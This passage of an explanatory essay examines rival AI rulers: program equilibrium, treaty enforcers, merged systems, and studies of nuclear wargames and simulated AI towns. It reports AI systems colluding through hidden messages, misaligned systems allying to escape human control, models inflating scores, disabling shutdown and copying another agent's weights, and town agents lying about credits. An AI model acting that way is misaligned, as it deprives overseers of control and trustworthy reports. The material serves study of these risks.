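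The result for one AGI doesn't extend easily to rival states. Saklakov's model assumes that a takeover always succeeds, but few states could be sure of defeating a rival of similar strength. If a takeover succeeded only half the time and failure meant shutdown, an attempt would be worth at most 49.5, slightly less than cooperation, even with no losses from the conflict itself. The model also leaves out bargaining. The authority either trusts the AGI or tries to shut it down, and the AGI either cooperates or fights, so neither can offer the other a share of anything.

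Saklakov's conjecture could still be true, since one aggressive ruler can start a war. He also notes that two aligned AGIs might fight over scarce resources, as A and B might over their strait. But proving that a single aggressive ruler makes conflict unavoidable would require a model in which AI rulers can lose wars, form alliances against an aggressor and buy each other off.

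## Could rival AI rulers strike deals, merge or side together against people?

Two AI rulers can both prefer a treaty to war and still fight, because each expects the other to break the treaty later. They could make the treaty hold by inspecting each other, building an enforcer together, or merging into one system. But if they can keep such agreements, they can also keep ones that harm the people they govern.

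### Reading the other side's code

Suppose two rulers, A and B, meet only once, and each must choose whether to leave the other's satellites alone (cooperate) or disable them (defect). The payoffs, with A's listed first, come from the prisoner's dilemma in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026).

| | B cooperates | B defects |
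|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 2, 2 | −1, 3 |
| **A defects** | 3, −1 | 0, 0 |

As in the delegation game, each side does better by defecting whatever the other does, so both defect and get nothing.

In *Program Equilibrium*, Tennenholtz (2004) changes the game so that each player submits a computer program that can read the other player's program before choosing a move. Suppose A's program cooperates if B's program is identical to it and otherwise defects. If B submits the same program, both cooperate and B gets 2. If B submits any other program, A's program defects and B gets at most 0. Neither ruler can gain by switching programs, so cooperation holds without a court to enforce it or a second meeting in which to punish defection.

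Tennenholtz also proves that programs like this can sustain any outcome that gives each player at least what it could get if the others did their worst to it. Readable code makes a good deal possible, but the rulers still have to agree on one, because many of the deals it can sustain are unfair. For example, both rulers could submit a program under which B always cooperates and A cooperates only 40% of the time. A would average 2.6 and B 0.2, but B would go along because any deviation would leave it with at most 0. Mutual defection also remains an equilibrium, since neither ruler can do better than defect against a program that always defects.

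The rule is also brittle, because two programs that behave identically but differ by one comma would defect against each other. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) therefore uses programs that prove facts about each other. *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (Critch, Dennis and Russell, 2022) applies the idea to institutions that can read each other's procedures. One of the paper's programs searches for a proof, up to a fixed length, that the other program will cooperate with it, and defects unless it finds one. Other programs can't exploit it, because it cooperates only after proving that they will cooperate too.

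When the program meets its own copy, both cooperate, even though each cooperates only if it can prove the other will, provided they can search for long enough proofs. This follows from a result in logic called Löb's theorem. If a system can prove that a statement would be true if it were provable in that system, then the system can prove the statement. A proof that the two copies cooperate would make them cooperate, and this can itself be proved from their code, so a proof that they cooperate exists.

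A small change in the design can reverse the result. A more trusting program cooperates unless it finds a proof that the other program will defect. Two such programs defect against each other, because finding a proof of defection is what makes them defect. Duclaux and colleagues prove that when the trusting program meets the cautious one, the trusting program cooperates and gets −1 while the cautious one defects. Critch and colleagues conclude that current game theory is poorly equipped to predict what such designs will do. A state that published its treaty software as a gesture of goodwill could end up worse off for doing so.

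### Networks are hard to read and easy to swap

The programs in these proofs are a few lines long, whereas a large neural network consists of billions of numbers, and nobody can yet predict from them, let alone prove, what it will do in a crisis. Inspectors can test the network, but one that kept a treaty in 10,000 exercises could still break it on receiving a code word they never tried. Duclaux and colleagues point out that testing deters cheating only if the system can't tell a test from the real thing.

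Tennenholtz's rule requires only a check that two files are identical, which can be done without understanding them. But if two states put their border forces under the same published model, each would still need to know that the other's forces were really run by that model, with the agreed instructions, and hadn't been switched to a different one. Duclaux and colleagues prove that if both players can change what their programs do without the other noticing, the only equilibrium outcomes left are those of the ordinary game, which in the satellite dilemma means that both defect.

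Even imperfect inspection can deter cheating, though. Suppose B has a probability d of discovering a swap in time, in which case it defects too and both get 0. A then gets 3 × (1 − d) on average by cheating and 2 by keeping its word, so a one-in-three chance of discovery is enough to deter it. If successful cheating were worth 20, because it disarmed B for good, B would need a 90% chance of discovering it. As mutual inspection improves, it could therefore support a fishing treaty long before it could support disarmament.

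In simulations with eight simple programs, Duclaux and colleagues let those that scored well become more common. Every simulated population reached full cooperation when the programs could read each other completely. When they could read less of each other, cooperation generally fell. The results depend on which programs are included, and none of the eight was a neural network.

### A jointly built enforcer

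Rulers that can't verify each other might build another system to punish whoever breaks the treaty, as the AI systems in the AI Futures Project story do before dividing up space. In the satellite dilemma, a ruler always gains exactly 1 by defecting, so a guaranteed fine of more than 1 would make cooperation the better choice. But an enforcer strong enough to fine either state is also dangerous to both if it has a flaw or a hidden loyalty.

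How much risk a state should accept depends on what the enforcer could do to it. In the dispute over the strait, suppose a treaty gives A 0.6 of the tolls, while war is worth 0.5 to it. If a corrupt enforcer would hand the whole strait to B, A should sign if the chance of corruption is below one in six. If a corrupt enforcer could also destroy A's state, a loss of 20, that limit falls to about one in 200.

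An enforcer should therefore have no more power than its job requires. For the strait, it might control only a shared bank account and pay out the tolls by a fixed formula. Both states could read a program that simple, but it could not judge whether a ship sank by accident or was attacked. An enforcer that could would probably be a large neural network, and the states would again face the problem of inspecting it.

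The builders would also have a reason to deceive each other, because each would want the enforcer to favour its own side. The more capable builder could probably hide a bias better than its rival could find one. Formal proof is a partial remedy. AI agents wrote most of the roughly 159,000 lines of code behind Duclaux and colleagues' results, but the researchers didn't have to trust the agents, because a proof-checking program verified every theorem. Rival states could check each other's work in the same way if they trusted the checker and agreed on the definitions. They would first have to state precisely, as a theorem, what the enforcer must do, which is easy for a rule like "it never pays out more than the account holds" but not for one like "it treats both states fairly in any crisis".

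Even an honest enforcer could keep enforcing a treaty after the conditions that made it sensible have changed. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* lists rigid and mistaken commitments among the dangers of systems that can bind themselves. A limit on each state's energy use might work well in one decade and be ruinous in the next. But if the two states can amend the treaty, the stronger one can press for better terms, which the enforcer was supposed to prevent.

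### One system with two masters

Two states could instead hand their affairs to one system that serves both. In *Servant of Many Masters*, Critch and Russell (2017) examine how such a system should treat principals who disagree about the facts. They look for efficient policies, meaning those that can't be changed to make one principal better off without making another worse off, as each judges by its own beliefs.

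When principals share the same beliefs, a theorem by the economist John Harsanyi applies: the system should give each principal's interests a fixed weight and maximise the weighted total. Critch and Russell prove that when beliefs differ, the weights must change as events unfold:

new weight ∝ old weight × the probability that principal gave to what happened

The system then rescales the weights so that they add up to 1. This works like a bet. In Critch and Russell's example, Alice is 90% sure that a cake will be red and Bob is 90% sure that it will be green. Each values a whole cake at 30, half a cake at 20 and no cake at 0. Splitting the cake gives each 20. If the whole cake instead goes to whoever was right, each expects 90% of 30, or 27, so both prefer the bet, although one of them will get nothing.

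Suppose states A and B start with equal weights in a merged system, but A assigns a drought a probability of 0.8 and B assigns it 0.4.

| What happens | A's calculation | B's calculation | New weights, A and B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drought | 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 | 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2 | Two thirds and one third |
| No drought | 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1 | 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3 | One quarter and three quarters |

By its own forecast, each state expects its weight to rise to about 0.58 on average, so both have a reason to sign.

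A state that expected its forecast to be wrong would not sign on these terms, but it would also have no reason to keep that forecast. If A thought B was the better forecaster, A should move its estimate towards B's, and the weights would then shift less. The theorem assumes that the principals know each other's beliefs and still disagree.

A confident but mistaken state is a bigger worry because it would sign willingly. Suppose the system uses the same forecasts for ten years, and four of those years bring a drought, as B expected. A's weight would fall from 50% to about 2%. A cautious government might insist on a minimum weight, such as 30%, even though this would generally make the policy less efficient by Critch and Russell's standard.

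A government whose weight had fallen to 2% would also want to leave, and might be able to if it still had an army. Critch and Russell acknowledge that the principals must remain willing to uphold the contract after its bets have been settled. They leave cases where principals keep some control over the system to later work. A complete merger, in which neither state had forces of its own, would make leaving impossible. If all the major powers joined, the world would become unipolar.

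Critch wrote the paper mainly to prevent an arms race between nations that can't agree on what a shared system should do. Shifting weights make sharing more attractive when the nations are deciding whether to sign an agreement or race.

### Whose deal is it?

Two AI systems negotiating for their states might make a deal with each other that harms those states. For example, each could agree not to report the other's security breaches. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* calls cooperation between AI systems collusion when people don't want it to happen. It lists steganography, hiding messages in ordinary-looking text, as one method. Two governments could read every word of a trade negotiation between their AI systems and miss a second negotiation hidden in the choice of words.

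The tools that would make treaties reliable could also make collusion among AI systems reliable. Duclaux and colleagues warn about the link between transparency and cooperation because many safety methods rely on AI systems to check one another. States would want their systems to be able to verify promises about missiles but not promises to deceive the states, and it is hard to see how they could allow one without the other.

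Misaligned systems might ally against people because human governments can retrain them or switch them off, so each gains if the other helps to hide evidence of its misalignment. Suppose each of two systems has a 10% chance of escaping human control alone, but together they have a 50% chance. If they split the gains equally, each can expect 25% of the prize from an alliance, compared with 10% alone. Copies of one model would find it easiest to ally, since they might share flawed goals and could use Tennenholtz's rule unchanged.

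But two systems that both reject human goals can still want completely different things. Once they had defeated people, each would be the other's most dangerous rival, and neither could easily commit to sharing. If both saw a 60% chance that they would then destroy each other, the alliance would be worth only 10% of the prize to each, no more than acting alone.

People could also try to divide the AI systems by rewarding one that exposed the other's plans. Duclaux and colleagues note that if each system is tempted to report the other, the colluders face a prisoner's dilemma of their own. But the systems would have to believe the promise of a reward, and a government that learns a system is misaligned has good reason to shut it down despite that promise.

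Different aims would probably do more to shorten an alliance between AI systems than to prevent one. The United States and the Soviet Union had very different aims in 1941, but they fought Germany together for more than three years. If AI systems stayed allied for that long, they might be able to remove people from power permanently.

### Do current models side with each other?

Some experiments test whether models treat their own kind differently from others. In *LLMs Trust Their Own*, Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026) gave 12 open-weight models questions from nine sets of tasks. Each question came with a wrong answer that seven supposed participants had all given. The researchers varied only which group the participants belonged to, and measured how often a model switched from its own answer to theirs.

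| Who gave the wrong answer | How often models adopted it | Statistically significant change? |
|---|---|---|
| Participants with no label | 13.3% | (baseline) |
| AI assistants | 17.4% | Yes |
| Humans | 11.8% | No |
| Models from the same family | 16.4% | No |
| Models from another family | 6.9% | Yes |
| The model's own colour group | 16.4% | Yes |
| The other colour group | 4.2% | Yes |

The models were somewhat more likely to follow other AI systems, but much less likely to follow models from a different family. A meaningless colour label produced the largest drop, so the lower likelihood of following other families doesn't seem to reflect any judgement about those models. Most of these effects disappeared when the models reasoned before answering, as an AI capable of running a state would presumably do before choosing its allies.

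It is less clear whether models trust machines or people more. *Language Models Exhibit Inconsistent Biases Towards Algorithmic Agents and Human Experts* (2026) adapted earlier studies of people's trust in algorithms to four model families and found inconsistent biases. Its main experiments date from 2024, and their results may have changed since then, according to the paper.

Del Giudice, Palma and colleagues (2026), in *Prompted Identity Degrades Cooperation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, had groups of nine to 25 agents from up to five open-weight model families play two games. In one, the group had to elect a leader, and in the other it had to agree which members to remove. No agent gained anything by favouring its own family. Yet factions formed along family lines in all 24 experiments with visible family names (each run 50 times) and in none of the 12 without them. Visible names also cut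 the groups' success rate from 96% to 81%.

Each family in these games consisted of copies of one model, so the experiment also shows how copies treat each other. The copies didn't band together when they had no names. When the researchers shuffled the names, agents sided with those who shared their false label, not with their real copies. If AI rulers behaved like this, a state might win a rival system's trust by passing off its own system as a copy of the rival's, though this would be harder if the rulers could inspect each other's files.

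These games gave the agents no chance to betray a human principal. Del Giudice and colleagues note that, outside such experiments, AI agents have already organised themselves in ways that nobody designed.

*Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* (Potter et al., 2026) comes closer to testing whether models would side with another AI against human instructions. The researchers gave eight leading models office tasks that put another AI agent at risk of shutdown. In one task, a model had to grade the agent's financial results, which were bad enough to trigger a shutdown. In another, it had to move only recent files off a server that was about to close, which meant leaving behind an older file containing the agent's weights.

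All eight models sometimes broke the rules to protect the other agent, although nobody had asked them to. Their methods included inflating scores, disabling the shutdown setting and copying the weights to another server. The highest rate was 99%. The models protected even agents they recognised as uncooperative, but they did more for those that had worked well with them. They also protected themselves more when another agent was present.

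*Peer preservation in LLMs*, a replication with five of the eight models, found the same general pattern but could not confirm the size of the effect. Rates for Gemini 3 Flash differed from the original by more than 20 percentage points. Unlike in Soffer and colleagues' experiment, more reasoning didn't reliably help. It reduced the behaviour in GPT-5.2 and Kimi K2.5 but increased it in Gemini. According to an AI classifier, in 99% of the Kimi K2.5 transcripts that showed misbehaviour, the model had identified the conflict with its instructions and given a reason for going ahead.

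The replication also replaced the AI agent with a human employee who would lose their job after a low score. Across the four models tested, protection of the human did not differ significantly from protection of the AI. The behaviour therefore looks more like leniency towards colleagues than solidarity among machines, which makes an alliance against people somewhat less worrying but would still be a problem for anyone auditing AI rulers. Two systems that had cooperated through ten years of daily negotiations might cover for each other even if neither wanted to take power.

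## How have current models behaved when given states or societies to run?

No AI system runs a state, so researchers have put models in charge of simulated states and societies. In some experiments, a model leads a nuclear power through a crisis, and in others, a group of models shares a town and makes its own laws. The results, which can look alarming, depend heavily on the rules of each simulation and sometimes on a single sentence in the instructions.

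### Three models in nuclear crises

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) ran 21 games among OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. Each model played each rival six times and a copy of itself once. The players led two invented countries that loosely resembled the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. One country had more than five times as many nuclear warheads as the other, which had a much larger army.

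Each turn, both models assessed the situation, predicted the other's next move, announced what they intended to do, and then secretly chose an action from a ladder of 30. Eight were concessions, from a symbolic gesture to complete surrender, and one returned all forces to their pre-crisis positions. The next 11 ran from diplomatic protests to all-out conventional war, and the last 10 from a nuclear warning to an attack on the enemy's capital and cities. The side that chose the higher rung generally gained territory, and a large enough lead won the game. Any nuclear move had a 5% to 15% chance of accidentally escalating by one to three rungs.

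In 20 of the 21 games, at least one model reached the rung for a limited nuclear strike or a higher one. This count probably overstates how often models used nuclear weapons, because two of the higher rungs are only threats. All-out nuclear war happened three times. Gemini chose it once, on the fourth turn of a game. The other two times, GPT-5.2 chose a lower rung and an accident escalated it to all-out war.

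| | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wins over other models, no deadline | 6 of 6 | 0 of 4 | 1 of 4 |
| Wins over other models, with a deadline | 2 of 6 | 6 of 8 | 3 of 8 |
| Reached the limited-strike rung or higher | 86% | 64% | 79% |
| Reached all-out nuclear war | 0% | 14%, by accident | 7% |
| Did roughly what it had announced | 72% | 75% | 50% |

Claude's average doesn't show that it matched its announcements much less often on larger moves. It did what it had announced 84% of the time on minor moves, but went further than it had announced in 60% to 70% of cases on larger ones. A rival or treaty partner that trusted Claude because of its record in small disputes would often have underestimated how far it would go in big ones.

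Deadlines changed GPT-5.2's behavior the most. In games that could run for 40 turns, it usually held back, and its opponents took advantage. It reached the limited-strike rung in one of six appearances. When games had to end within 12 to 20 turns, it reached that rung in all eight appearances. In one of these games, Gemini concluded that GPT-5.2's nuclear warnings were bluffs, because GPT-5.2 had repeatedly threatened more than it carried out. On turn 19, GPT-5.2 ordered several nuclear strikes on military targets in the disputed area, and an accident turned them into an attack on cities.

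The deadlines may not have caused the change by themselves, because the games with deadlines also had different stories. Models in the games without a deadline were defending an alliance or contesting world leadership, while a player in the games with one might learn that its enemy planned to overthrow its government, or that success required "decisive nuclear action". Payne acknowledges that he can't fully separate the effect of the deadline from that of the story. Playing the same story with and without a deadline would separate them.

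### Why nobody gave way

In roughly 650 decisions, no model chose any of the eight concessions, even when it was losing badly. Payne calls this "somewhat alarming" and suggests that training might make models able to escalate but not to give in, or that they might predict that any concession would ruin their reputation.

A simpler explanation may be that the models refused to concede because they understood the game's rules. Players won by gaining territory, and a player that conceded while its rival advanced would lose some. One side's gain was always the other's loss, so no deal could leave both better off. In Fearon's account of war, such deals almost always exist. Some players were also warned in their instructions that backing down would make allies defect or encourage challengers around the world.

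The finding also needs a qualification, because models chose 45 times to return all their forces to their original positions, which most people would call a withdrawal. But they never gave up something they had held before the crisis.

After a nuclear move, the opponent de-escalated only about a quarter of the time. Payne treats this as evidence against the idea that nuclear threats deter. But backing down usually meant losing territory, and deaths didn't affect the score, so the players had much less reason to back down than real leaders do.

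Rival states might run the same model, which makes the games between copies relevant. Two copies of Claude crossed the nuclear threshold by turn 4, and their game was over by turn 7. Two copies of GPT-5.2 played for 40 turns without going beyond nuclear warnings. Each model played itself only once, so these results show only that sharing a model doesn't guarantee peace.

### What changes when the question changes

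Experiments like Payne's go back at least to January 2024, when Rivera and colleagues had five models run invented countries during a crisis lasting 14 simulated days. The models chose from 27 actions, from negotiating to starting a war. According to *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025), they all escalated at first, and none de-escalated over the course of a simulation. In rare cases, they used nuclear weapons.

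A much larger experiment came from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American think tank, and the company Scale AI. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) collected about 380,000 multiple-choice answers from eight models. Two specialists in international relations wrote 151 scenarios, and the researchers put real countries into them. About half the scenarios were crises in which a nuclear-armed state had to decide how far to escalate.

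Every model recommended using nuclear weapons in less than 2% of its answers about these crises, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never did. Threats were much more common, appearing in 8% to 22% of answers. Jensen and colleagues asked for one recommendation at a time, with no opponent to beat and no territory to win, so the difference from Payne's results doesn't show that models have become more peaceful.

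The answers were also unstable. Jensen and colleagues asked every question five times, with the options in a new random order each time. A model gave the same answer all five times on only 43% of the crisis questions. On 24%, it recommended a nuclear threat or strike in some runs but not in others, so a president who disliked the advice could quite possibly get the opposite by asking again.

Models also advised countries differently, recommending a nuclear threat or strike in 31% of answers when they advised North Korea but only 10% when they advised the United States. Some of this difference may reflect the countries' actual policies, since models advising China often mentioned its promise not to use nuclear weapons first. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* describes an earlier benchmark in which models were most aggressive when they played the United States. That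 benchmark covered foreign policy more broadly, so the two results may not conflict, but neither supports the simple claim that models favour one country.

Jensen and colleagues then repeated a small sample of questions with "none of the above" as an extra option. On arms control, models chose it in 14 of 24 answers, and all 14 proposed cooperating on certain conditions. In the main test, Gemini and the Chinese model GLM had refused to cooperate on arms control about 70% of the time. Some of those refusals may have been objections to the terms offered, not to cooperation itself. Payne's ladder also lacked an option for conditional cooperation, since a model could propose a ceasefire only by stopping its own operations first.

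Wording can matter even more than the options. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) asked nine models to choose the last move in a game where only their side had nuclear weapons. A nuclear launch guaranteed victory, and nobody could retaliate. Each model played 30 times for every combination of scenario and language. In the scenario where its side was already winning easily, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 40% of the English runs and none of the Japanese ones.

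Touchent next kept the question in English and told Claude which language to reason in. Claude launched in 93% of runs when told to reason in English and 37% when told to reason in Japanese. With no instruction about language, it had launched in 40%. Few officials would expect such an instruction to affect whether their country used nuclear weapons.

Five other models, including GPT-5.2, launched in most runs whatever the language. Yet GPT-5.2 usually held back in Payne's games without a deadline, and it almost never recommended a nuclear strike in Jensen and colleagues' experiment. It behaved differently across three experiments published in the same year, and its willingness to launch seems to depend at least as much on how it interprets its task as on any fixed character.

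Few studies compare models with people. Lamparth and colleagues (2024) compared models with national-security experts in a US-China war game without nuclear options. Jensen and colleagues report that the models could be more aggressive than the experts and that changes to the scenario affected their answers.

### Five simulated towns

*Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026) studied societies of AI agents instead of national leaders. The researchers' company, Emergence AI, built a simulated town with more than 40 locations, including a town hall, a library and a police station. They ran five versions for up to 15 days, each with ten agents. Four versions each used a single model for all ten agents, and the fifth used a mix of four models.

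In this experiment, the models were the inhabitants and made their own laws by voting. A separate administrator program put those laws into effect. No model governed a town, though the experiment is often retold that way.

The agents needed energy to survive and had to buy it with credits. They earned credits by describing their achievements to their neighbours, who voted on which agents deserved a grant. Any agent could propose a law, which passed if 70% of agents supported it. The rules prohibited assault, theft and arson, but the software allowed agents to commit them.

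| Inhabitants | Survivors | Crimes | Voting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 of 10 | None | 332 votes on 58 proposals, 98% in favour |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10 of 10 | Many, throughout the run | Moderate turnout, with real disagreement |
| GPT-5-mini | 0 of 10 | Few | No votes |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0 of 10, all dead within four days | Many, until the last agent died | A few proposals, nearly all votes in favour |
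| A mixture of all four | 3 of 10 | 237 | Highest turnout, close to deadlock |

An agent could die only by running out of energy or being removed by a vote. Since GPT-5-mini's agents never voted, they must all have run out of energy. A society can therefore fail without violence because nobody organises what everyone needs.

Claude's town was the calmest, and its inhabitants rarely disagreed. About 98% of their 332 votes were in favour of a proposal, although the instructions told agents not to vote for everything. Akkil and colleagues regard anything above 85% as rubber-stamping. The 98% may exaggerate the agreement, because a proposal passed automatically once six agents besides its author had supported it, and slower opponents may have had no chance to vote. Even so, the ten copies of one model did little to check each other. An AI-ruled state that staffed its cabinet, courts and audit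 office with copies of one system might have the same problem.

Claude's agents also lied, even though their town recorded no crimes. Akkil and colleagues compared what agents said with the town's financial records and confirmed 18 cases in which a Claude agent claimed to have no credits while holding some, usually to get more from its neighbours. This was the highest total in any town, but Grok's agents told four such lies in the four days their town lasted, about the same number per day. The totals also count one lie told to five neighbours as five cases. Claude's town therefore wasn't clearly less honest than the others.

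The instructions encouraged some of the trouble. One role called for manufacturing conflict, and another for taking whatever the agent could. Every agent learned that it could gain influence by punching or intimidating others, and that violence was a crime. All five towns had the same roles and rules, so the instructions don't explain why the models behaved so differently, but they do make the amount of crime weak evidence of how the models would behave under more sensible instructions.

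Akkil and colleagues ran each town several times and saw the same general outcomes, but all the figures here come from a single run of each town.

### When different models live together

In the mixed town, three agents used Gemini, three used Grok, two used Claude and two used GPT-5-mini. Two of the Gemini agents committed 216 of the 237 crimes. The third, whose role was to manufacture conflict, committed only three. So neither an agent's role nor its model fully explains how many crimes it committed.

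Crimes made up 4.6% of the actions of Grok's agents in their own town, but only 0.4% in the town they shared with other models' agents. Gemini's rate fell slightly, from 5.3% to 4.2%. Claude's rose from zero to 0.04% because of a single agent, Kade. A Gemini agent called Flora had burned down Kade's home twice and the library twice. Kade then threatened Flora and stole from it twice.

Akkil and colleagues take these changes as evidence that an agent's alignment depends partly on the society around it. Another possible explanation for Kade's case is that Claude was always willing to retaliate but had no reason to in a town where nobody burned anything down. Either way, testing a system only among its own copies wouldn't show how it would treat a hostile neighbour. A government could buy a system with a perfect record and see it behave differently in its first border dispute with another supplier's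 system.

The exact crime figures deserve some caution. One of the paper's tables gives Flora 28 acts of arson, while an appendix gives it 56.

The mixed town also showed how a government of AI agents can act on false records. As agents died, the others proposed creating a new one called Lux, and the town hall marked the proposal as implemented. The survivors set up a welcome programme and published a letter to Lux, who never appeared. Officials who rely on records from other AI agents could similarly believe that a hospital or an army unit exists when it doesn't.

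In 2025, Payne and Baptiste Alloui-Cros ran a simpler test of how different companies' models treat each other, a tournament of repeated prisoner's dilemmas that produced nearly 32,000 decisions. Google's Gemini exploited opponents who cooperated and retaliated against those who didn't. OpenAI's models kept cooperating, which was disastrous when their opponents were hostile. Anthropic's Claude adapted more to its opponents. OpenAI's results resemble GPT-5.2's losses in the crisis games without a deadline. A state whose system cooperated this readily would be a good neighbour, but it could lose a great deal to a state with a more ruthless system.

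### How much would carry over to a real government?

These experiments are far too small to rule out rare disasters. Claude never reached all-out nuclear war in its 14 appearances in Payne's tournament, counting both copies in the game against itself. But if it had a 15% chance of doing so in each appearance, and the appearances were independent, it would still have a 10% chance of never doing so in 14. Showing with 95% confidence that the rate was below one in 1,000 would take about 3,000 games without all-out nuclear war. Even then, the result would apply only to those rules and that version of the model.

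Newer models have replaced the ones Payne used, and Akkil and colleagues chose cheaper models because running ten agents for 15 days would otherwise have cost too much. A stronger model might have saved GPT-5-mini's town. It might also have been better at winning Payne's crises, but that would not necessarily have made the crises safer.

The models may also have treated the scenarios as games. Touchent presented the launch decision as a move in an academic game because several models refused to answer when asked directly about a nuclear strike. A model might be more careful with a real country, just as people who play board games aggressively are usually harmless in real life. But a model that suspects it is being tested might also behave better than it would in real use. None of these experiments shows which effect is stronger.

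Payne compares his models' readiness to use nuclear weapons with the behaviour of national leaders since 1945. This isn't a fair comparison, because those leaders and their families could have died in the wars they started. A fairer test would have people play the same game under the same rules. If they launched nearly as often, the game would explain the high rates better than the use of AI would.

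A government would also add its own documents, instructions and checks to a model. Jensen and colleagues warn that the resulting system may behave differently from the model alone and needs its own tests. Suppliers could fix some of the problems above, for example by making a system ask for more options when none is acceptable.

The instability is the finding most likely to hold beyond these experiments, because it appeared with different models, rules and researchers. Officials who use an AI system only for advice can guard against it by asking the same question several times, in different words, and treating conflicting answers as a warning. Officials in an AI-ruled state could run the same check, but they could not reject the decision if the answers conflicted.

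## Would people fare better under several AI rulers than under one?

People who cannot reject their AI ruler's decisions might still be better off if other AI systems ruled elsewhere. A single system governing the whole world would have no rival to expose its mistakes, and its subjects would have nowhere else to go. But several rulers would compete, and a ruler that has to keep up with its rivals may devote few resources to people who don't make it stronger.

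### The case for several

*Multipolar AI is Underrated*, an essay from the non-profit Foresight Institute, which funds research on decentralised AI, argues that people give too little thought to what could go wrong with a single power. It might permanently impose values that much of the world rejects. Ruthless people would compete to control it, and one accident or successful attack could make the whole system fail. A single organisation would probably spend less on catching deception by its own AI than many rivals would in total. In a divided world, a religious minority or an unusual community would need only one ruler willing to tolerate it.

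Suppose that any AI ruler has a 20% chance of being terrible for its people. Each person then faces a 20% chance of a terrible life, whether one AI rules the world or five each rule a fifth of humanity. If the five turn out well or badly independently, the chance that everyone has a terrible ruler falls from 20% to about one in 3,000, but the chance that at least some people do rises from 20% to 67%.

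Several rulers are therefore better if the well-ruled states can rescue people from the badly ruled ones, or at least keep a decent way of life going somewhere. They are worse if one bad ruler can ruin everyone, for example with an engineered disease, because the chance of having at least one bad ruler would be 67% with five rulers, compared with 20% with one. The Foresight essay accepts that spreading dangerous technology to more actors is a drawback. The advantage also disappears if the five rulers are copies of one system, since they would probably all fail together.

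A commenter on the essay adds that people too weak to defeat either of two superintelligent systems might still be strong enough to decide which one won a war. That would give people some bargaining power, but only while the two systems were evenly matched and hadn't made a deal with each other.

### What history supports

The essay also claims that, historically, unipolar government has tended to go with totalitarianism, human rights abuses and even genocide, while systems with several centres of power have proved more resilient and better for people. It makes this claim in one sentence and gives no examples.

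Nobody has ever ruled the whole world, so the evidence comes from individual states and empires. Nazi Germany, Stalin's Soviet Union and Cambodia under the Khmer Rouge are good examples of the danger of unipolar rule if "unipolar" means that nobody inside the country could check the ruler. But all three existed in a world of several powers. History therefore strongly supports having courts, parties and newspapers that can resist a government, but gives much weaker support for a world of several AI-ruled states, each of which would be as unchecked at home as those regimes were.

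Foreign powers did end two of the three regimes. The Allies defeated Germany in 1945, and Vietnam drove the Khmer Rouge from power in 1979. By then the two regimes had killed millions of people and attacked the countries that defeated them. An AI ruler that mistreated only its own people might never provoke a rival to intervene.

A divided world has also given persecuted people somewhere to go. After Louis XIV outlawed Protestantism in France in 1685, perhaps 200,000 Protestants escaped to countries such as England, Prussia and the Dutch Republic. But divided Europe was also often at war, and the Thirty Years' War killed perhaps a fifth of the people in the German lands.

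### An economy that doesn't need people

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom argues that employers in a multipolar economy would have no reason to pay people enough to live on if AI systems could do every job for less than it costs to feed a person. He compares people to horses, whose numbers in the United States fell from about 26 million in 1915 to about 2 million by the early 1950s as cars and tractors replaced them.

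An AI economy might grow so fast that even small investors became rich. Savings of $10,000 that earned 30% a year would be worth about $1.9 million after 20 years. People who owned nothing would depend on charity or the state. Even the investors would be safe only while their ruler respected property, and a ruler preparing for war might well take money from shareholders who did no work.

AI workers might fare badly too. An AI system can be copied almost at once, while a person takes years to raise and train. As long as an extra copy earned more than it cost to run, someone would have a reason to make it, so earnings would fall until they barely covered electricity and hardware. If the copies could suffer, enormous numbers of them might live in misery. If they had no feelings, Bostrom warns, the economy could achieve extraordinary things that nobody would be there to enjoy.

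### Firms that nobody steers

Competition could displace people even if no AI system decided to get rid of them. Andrew Critch describes how in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021). In his main story, companies buy software that reads their accounts and messages and recommends more profitable decisions. Managers soon let it direct their staff. Companies that don't adopt it fall behind, so the software spreads through nearly every industry and replaces some chief executives.

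The most automated companies can make deals faster, so they trade more and more with each other. Suppliers of materials, buildings and electricity join with robotic manufacturers that can make almost anything to form a "production web" that needs nothing from other companies. One company in the web develops software that can improve the management software. Within a few years, nearly all the human workers have left with generous retirement packages.

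Human institutions then lose control over the companies. In one version, the companies switch to digital currencies because banks are too slow, which leaves auditors with little to examine. In another, the banks automate and regulators demand more reports, but some countries loosen their rules to attract the companies, and their economies boom. Stricter countries have to follow or lose influence. Lawyers struggle to prove that the companies do any harm, because goods are cheap and plentiful.

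By the time people realise that the companies' goals don't include keeping humans alive, governments can shut the companies down only by fighting a civil war against them and everyone who depends on them. The companies gradually use up or destroy farmland, drinking water and oxygen, and humanity dies out.

Critch tells the story several times, with managers losing their jobs first in one version and engineers in another, to show that the ending doesn't depend on who takes which step. He compares the process to a group walking to a restaurant. If one person wanders off, the rest keep going and the straggler hurries to catch up. Reforming one company would likewise change little, because its rivals would overtake it. He therefore wants to reduce competitive pressure as well as make each AI system safe.

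Some readers objected that this could happen only if the AI systems were badly misaligned. They argued that a system loyal to its shareholders would not let them suffocate, and that loyal AI advisers would warn the major governments in time. Critch replied that loyalty comes in degrees, and that each board, afraid of falling behind, would tell its automated chief executive to consult the board less often, while wishing that every other board would stop doing the same.

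The objection is a good one today, because a few large governments could probably stop such companies long before the oxygen ran low. It is weaker for a world of AI-ruled states, because the governments would be competing with each other too. A ruler that kept farmland for its people while its rivals covered theirs with factories would be in the same position as a company that refused to automate.

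### What kindness costs

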